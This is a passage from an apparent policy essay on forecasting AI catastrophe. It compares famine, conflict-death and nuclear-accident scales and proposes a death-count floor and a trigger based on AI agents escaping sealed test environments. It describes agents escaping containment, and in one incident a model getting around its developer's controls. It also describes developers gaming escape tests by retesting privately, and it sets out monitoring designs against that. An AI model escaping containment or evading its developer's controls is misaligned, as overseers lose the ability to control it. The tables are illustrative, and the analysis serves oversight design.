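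The current evidence best supports updating risk estimates separately for each route to catastrophe. Rising use is well documented in targeting and drones, which matter mainly for escalation and the spread of skills. It is poorly documented in nuclear warning and in general-purpose agents with access to command networks, where a failure could do the most damage. Forecasters have reason to be more uncertain about these last two uses, but not to assume they have grown as fast as the others.

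The next table shows how much each observation might change an estimate of 2 per cent. The probabilities in the second and third columns are invented.

| Observation in the next five years | Chance if a catastrophe is coming | Chance if not | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear state relies on AI warning with no independent check | 60% | 30% | 3.9% | 1.2% |
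| Autonomous systems of two states exchange fire without orders | 20% | 4% | 9.3% | 1.7% |
| Terrorists use AI-coordinated weapons copied from an army | 30% | 10% | 5.8% | 1.6% |

The exchange of fire raises the estimate most because it is five times as likely in the dangerous kind of world as in the other. It is rare in both, so its absence lowers the estimate only slightly. The last column is right only if outsiders would learn of the event. Governments keep their warning systems secret, so a lack of reports about an unchecked AI system should lower the estimate by much less than the table shows. A forecaster who saw two of these events couldn't simply multiply their ratios, because one careless government might have caused both.

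It is unclear whether any published forecast has changed because of military AI. Forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey revised their estimates of a deadly disease outbreak in response to a laboratory trial, not to anything in a war. Kempkey and colleagues did study war, but they published no total to revise. Forecasters could make later revisions easier to check by publishing, with each estimate, the chance they give to a further rise in military AI and the risk they would expect without that rise.

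## What would a usable minimum threshold have to specify?

Forecasters can check their estimates only if somebody records which events count as catastrophes and applies the same rules every year. Nobody keeps such a record for AI. Long-running records exist for famines, armed conflicts and nuclear accidents, and the disputes over them show which rules an AI threshold would need.

### The famine scale

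The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a partnership of UN agencies, aid organisations and governments, sorts places into five phases of hunger. According to the IPC (2024), an area is in famine when it reaches three thresholds: at least 20 per cent of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30 per cent of children under five are acutely malnourished, and at least 2 people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation or from malnutrition combined with disease. In an area with 500,000 people, that death rate means 100 deaths a day.

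A working group of analysts in each country makes the first assessment. Any finding of famine then goes to a Famine Review Committee of four to six independent experts, who usually take two to three weeks (FEWS NET, *The Famine Review Process and Famine Review Committee (FRC)*, 2024). The committee judges whether the evidence supports the finding, but governments or international agencies usually make the formal declaration.

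In a war, data on at least one of the three thresholds are often missing. Analysts can still classify an area as in famine "with reasonable evidence" if they have clear evidence that it has reached two thresholds and judge that it has probably reached the third.

The IPC Famine Review Committee found famine in Gaza Governorate in August 2025. Aid organisations had planned a representative household survey during that year's ceasefire, but fighting resumed before they could carry it out. The committee therefore used measurements of children's upper arms, mostly from vaccination and feeding programmes, with a threshold of 15 per cent instead of the 30 per cent that applies to weight for height. JURIST's *Famine confirmed in Gaza, sparking renewed calls for ceasefire and humanitarian access* (2025) reports that Israel's foreign ministry accused the IPC of halving its standard "for this report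 only". The committee replied in *Additional Considerations from the Famine Review Committee Relating to Gaza Analyses* (2025) that it had used 15 per cent in every Gaza review since March 2024, and that four of its five reviews had not found famine.

This is a good answer to the charge that the committee changed its rule, but it doesn't prove that 15 per cent is the right number. The committee calculated from regional surveys that malnutrition is 1.9 times as common by weight for height as by arm measurement, so a threshold of 30 per cent by weight for height corresponds to about 16 per cent by arm measurement. *Systematic distortions in the IPC's Gaza report of August 25* (Israel Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) gives a ratio of 1.3, which would put the arm-measurement threshold at about 23 per cent. An area at 18 per cent would exceed the committee's threshold but not this higher one.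 The committee acknowledges that different ways of calculating the ratio give somewhat different results.

Governments can also pressure the people who keep the record. An Israeli official threatened to ask donors to stop funding the IPC unless it produced a new report within two weeks, according to Al-Monitor (2025). Sudan suspended its participation just before a report expected to find famine in five areas (Reuters, *Sudan drops out of hunger-monitor system on eve of famine report*, 2024). Alex de Waal, head of the World Peace Foundation, told the BBC that Israel prevents humanitarian data collection and then complains about the quality of the data. If the IPC required complete data, a government could prevent a finding of famine by keeping researchers out.

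Other critics think the death threshold is too high for some places. De Zwarte, de Waal and Lumey point out in *Rethinking current famine classification* that fewer than 0.1 people per 10,000 died each day in Gaza before the war, so deaths there would have to rise more than twentyfold to reach the threshold, compared with six- or sevenfold in rural Somalia. But a relative threshold also has a drawback, because if a sevenfold rise counted everywhere, Gaza would reach the threshold at about a third of the death rate required in rural Somalia.

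### Conflict deaths and nuclear accidents

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) in Sweden has a much simpler rule. It counts a dispute over government or territory as a state-based armed conflict if fighting between two parties, at least one of them a government, causes at least 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year. At 1,000 deaths in a year, the conflict counts as a war. UCDP's researchers decide this mainly from news and other published reports, and no government has to approve the result. When reports disagree, the researchers publish low and best estimates.

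Any such rule produces odd results near its edges. A conflict that killed 24 people in December and 24 in January would never enter the record. Fighting between two armed groups goes into a separate dataset if neither is a government, and deaths from wartime hunger or disease don't count as battle deaths. In 2008 Obermeyer, Murray and Gakidou used household surveys from 13 countries to argue that wars had killed about three times as many people as were counted in a dataset based on the Uppsala definitions. Michael Spagat and other critics replied that the surveys and the dataset measured different kinds of death. Both sides could be partly right, since reporters miss many deaths in places they can't reach.

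The International Nuclear Event Scale runs from 0 to 7, and each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. The country where an event happens assigns the level, which can be provisional while data are missing. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident of March 2011 at 4, and while that rating stood, France's regulator publicly put the accident at 6. Japan raised its rating to 5 within a week and to 7 a month after the accident. Some people then objected that this was the same rating as Chernobyl's, although Fukushima had released only about a tenth as much radioactive material. A country that rates its own accidents has a motive to start low, but Japan also had very little information in the first days.

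### Two illustrative thresholds

Anterola and colleagues want AI companies to share a minimum threshold and a procedure for measuring it, with each company free to be stricter. The table lists what the rules would have to settle, judging by the three older scales. It fills in each item for a severity floor, which defines the smallest harm that counts as a catastrophe, and for a minimum trigger, a simple signal that is good enough to act on. Both are illustrations, and other choices could be just as reasonable.

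| What to settle | Severity floor | Minimum trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | More than 50 deaths | At least 3 escapes from a sealed test environment in 50 runs |
| Period | One attack or accident, counting deaths within 90 days | Before a model's first use, including inside the company, then every three months |
| Causal test | An AI system probably carried out, or substantially helped with, a step that led to the deaths | The agent reached an outside computer, even if a tester's mistake made this possible |
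| Scope | All users, including armed forces, with deaths in war listed separately | All agents from large developers, released or not, including those sold to armed forces |
| Indicator | Death tolls from two independent sources | A standard test that an outside laboratory runs |
| Baseline | None: deaths that might have happened anyway still count | None: competitors' results make no difference |
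| Uncertainty | "Confirmed" if the lowest credible toll is above 50, "probable" if only the best estimate is, "unresolved" if nobody can establish AI's role | An unfinished test counts as a crossing after 30 days |
| Revision | Once a year, with notice, applying old and new rules together for three years | The same, running old and new tests together |
| Publisher | A university team | A regulator |
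| Response | None, because it is only a record | The developer cuts off the agent's internet access until an outside auditor approves the repairs |

The floor leaves out injuries and money because counting them would require deciding how many injuries or dollars equal one death. It includes war so that readers can use the record to tell whether military AI is becoming more harmful. The trigger is set at three escapes in 50 runs because rare accidents will seldom set it off, but most models that escape in a tenth of runs will.

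Here is how a university team might apply the floor to a year of invented events:

| Event | Deaths: best estimate (range) | AI's role | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical attack on a concert | 60 (58–62) | Chat records show that a model supplied the method | Confirmed, civilian |
| Air strike on a market | 70 (40–90) | The army admits that software proposed the target | Probable, war |
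| Attack on a hospital's computers | 45 (45) | An AI agent acted alone | Below the floor |
| Drone attack on a town | 200 (180–220) | Nobody recovered the drones | Unresolved, war |
| Factory explosion | 80 (80) | Staff used a chatbot, but only for letters | Not an AI event |

The team would report one confirmed catastrophe, one probable and one unresolved. A newspaper that reported only the confirmed case would leave out both events in the war, where evidence is hardest to get. If someone later found a drone and showed that a pilot had steered it to the target, the team would reclassify the attack and record the date and reason.

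In the same year, the laboratory tests four models against the trigger. Three of them complete 50 runs each and escape 0, 2 and 4 times. The developer of the fourth withdraws it after 20 runs and one escape. The model with four escapes crosses the trigger. The withdrawn model also crosses it if its developer doesn't finish the test within 30 days. The model with two escapes passes, but its true escape rate could be as high as 14 per cent. The regulator should therefore publish each model's score and margin of error, not just whether it passed.

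### Scores just below the line

An area enters phase 3 ("crisis") of the IPC famine scale when at least 20 per cent of its people are in that phase or worse, and donors treat this as a sign of urgent need. UC Santa Barbara's *Global measure underestimates the severity of food insecurity* describes a study, led by Erin Lentz, of nearly 10,000 IPC assessments from 2017 to 2023. If the threshold did not influence the analysts, the number of areas should change smoothly as the share of people in crisis or worse rises from, say, 15 to 25 per cent, but the team found too many areas just below 20 per cent.

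Many aid officials had suspected the opposite, that analysts exaggerated hunger to attract money. Kathy Baylis, one of the researchers, thinks analysts fear this accusation and choose the lower number when in doubt. The team estimated from the underlying surveys that 293.1 million people were in crisis or worse, compared with 226.9 million in the official assessments. The bunching is stronger evidence than the total because, as the preprint *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* acknowledges, nobody can observe the true number of hungry people.

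AI developers would have a much stronger motive to score just below a threshold, since crossing it could prevent a product launch. A model that escapes in 10 per cent of runs would have only an 11 per cent chance of passing one 50-run test. If its developer could take the test ten times in private and submit the best result, the chance would rise to 69 per cent.

An outside laboratory can prevent this by registering every test before it starts and publishing every score. Outsiders could then check whether scores bunch just below the threshold of three escapes. If 12 of 40 models scored exactly 2 and none scored 3, the results should be investigated. The regulator could also reduce the advantage of scoring 2 instead of 3 by requiring closer monitoring after one escape and keeping the internet ban for three.

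### Quiet revision

The IPC publishes the history of its manual, which records that version 3.0 added rules for areas that aid workers can barely reach (IPC, 2019). But even a published revision can change the count of past famines. In 2020 the review committee classified part of South Sudan as "Famine Likely", a label the IPC then used when data were too thin for a full classification. The IPC later replaced that label with "famine with reasonable evidence", and its factsheet now lists South Sudan in 2020 as one of four confirmed famines in 15 years. Under the old labels, there would be three confirmed famines and one likely famine. An AI record could avoid this confusion by giving the counts under both the old and new labels.

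The record also has to show whether a classification changed because it was wrong or because conditions changed. De Zwarte and her co-authors wrote that the IPC "retracted" its Gaza famine declaration in December 2025. But that month the IPC Famine Review Committee reaffirmed that famine conditions had existed from July to mid-August, and left all its classifications as published. Wageningen University & Research explains that the classification changed because key indicators had fallen below the threshold. Start and end dates in the record would have made this clear. Likewise, if a developer repairs a model and it then passes the test, the regulator should add the new result and keep the old one.

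### Alarms that bring no action

The August 2025 finding followed five earlier IPC assessments of Gaza, according to CSIS's *Tracking Gaza’s Descent into Famine*. The review committee describes a cycle in which restrictions on supplies increase malnutrition, the IPC raises the alarm, and more supplies enter. Malnutrition then falls slightly, and after a few months the restrictions return. Some action has generally followed the alarms, but not enough to end the crisis.

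Successful warnings are also hard to tell from false ones. Hope Michelson, who led the study on undercounting, says that if hunger assessments are correct and effective, "they're always wrong", because aid prevents what they predicted. The review committee argues that people should call such forecasts effective, not inaccurate. That is fair, but a bad forecaster could use the same excuse. Forecasters can guard against this by stating the conditions in advance, for example that malnutrition will pass 15 per cent by June if fewer than 200 lorries a day enter. Low malnutrition would then show that the forecast was wrong if only 100 lorries a day had entered, but would leave it untested if 500 had.

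An AI trigger should go off before the evidence is certain, while there is still time to act. The World Peace Foundation's *Can we Compare Famines?* calls famine an arbitrary threshold and argues that the response is already failing when a crisis comes close to it. The rules for an AI trigger should name who must do what by which date, and the regulator should then publish whether they did it.

An early trigger will cause some false alarms. If laboratories tested 40 models four times a year, and each model escaped in only 1 per cent of runs, models would cross the trigger about twice a year, which developers could probably tolerate. With a trigger of one escape in 50 runs, models would cross it about 63 times a year, and people would soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

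### One threshold, a graded scale or separate indicators

Areas in the same IPC phase can differ greatly. *Inside the black box*, a working paper on the consistency of IPC assessments, gives the example of two areas in phase 4, the level below famine. In one, 20 per cent of people are in phase 4 or worse, and in the other 85 per cent are. A minimum threshold of 50 deaths for AI has the same fault, since it treats 60 deaths the same as 60,000 and excludes the hospital attack that killed 45.

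A graded scale would keep more of this information. If level 1 covered 6 to 50 deaths, level 2 covered 51 to 500, and so on, with each upper limit ten times the last, the hospital attack would be at level 1 and the concert attack at level 2. But every new level adds a boundary to argue about, and the data would miss small events in countries with little press freedom.

The nuclear scale also includes near misses, because regulators can assign a level when safety barriers fail even if nobody is hurt. The damaged reactor lid at Davis-Besse, for example, was rated level 3. This is useful for telling the public how seriously to take an event, but less so for measuring a trend, because ten level-2 events in a year could mean many injuries or none.

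Separate indicators can show changes that a combined index would hide. Suppose that deaths in confirmed and probable AI catastrophes fall from 130 to 65 in a year, while the number of models that escape their tests rises from 2 to 4. An index that multiplied the two figures would stay the same, although deaths had halved and escapes had doubled. But with separate figures, companies and campaigners can each quote the one that suits them. Famine analysts face a similar difficulty. *Inside the black box* examined 1,849 assessments and found that working groups often gave the same hunger indicators different weights, and that the IPC's guidance allowed them to reach a wide range of conclusions from the same evidence.

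For AI, a graded scale suits the record of deaths, because adding an entry doesn't require a yes-or-no decision. A developer must decide whether to disconnect an agent, however, so the trigger for that should remain a single cutoff. Combining the scale and the trigger into one index would make both harder to interpret.

### Who could keep the record in late 2026

Under California's law, developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a short description. The law doesn't let the office demand a technical investigation. The public receives only a yearly summary, which outsiders couldn't use to classify individual events. Large developers also send the office quarterly summaries of the risks from their internal use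 of models, but they choose which assessments to carry out.

That may change, because an executive order calls for state agencies to recommend a broader definition that covers incidents like the Hugging Face breach. The institute wants developers to report every case in which a model gets around its developer's controls, even if no one is harmed, and wants the state to have the power to compel records and testimony. With those powers, California could run something like the trigger, but it still couldn't keep the floor because it would learn little about foreign companies and nothing about most armies.

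The EU's AI Office can learn of smaller harms, because a single death to which a model indirectly contributed is a serious incident under the AI Act. But legislators wrote that definition for finished AI systems, and "serious harm to property" seems to mean physical damage. The European Commission's guidelines, which don't bind companies or courts, add serious cybersecurity breaches. The duty to report may also depend on whether a model is on the EU market. An internal OpenAI model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released during the incident, also took part. If only internal models had been involved, OpenAI might have had no duty to report it. The office can share some of what it learns with American regulators. The Act doesn't cover systems for purely military use.

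In September 2026 the US government announced a channel with China for AI incidents. It could carry warnings about military systems, which neither California nor the AI Office can demand, and could help each government tell an accident from an attack. But each side would choose what to disclose, and neither has much reason to admit that its weapon went out of control. Messages between governments are also usually secret, so the channel is a poor basis for a public record.

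A university team like Uppsala's would be better placed to apply the minimum threshold. It could count deaths from public sources, whoever caused them, without a government's permission. It would need funding that neither AI companies nor governments could easily withdraw. It would have to leave many wartime events unresolved, but for each one it could publish which army or company holds the records needed to resolve it.
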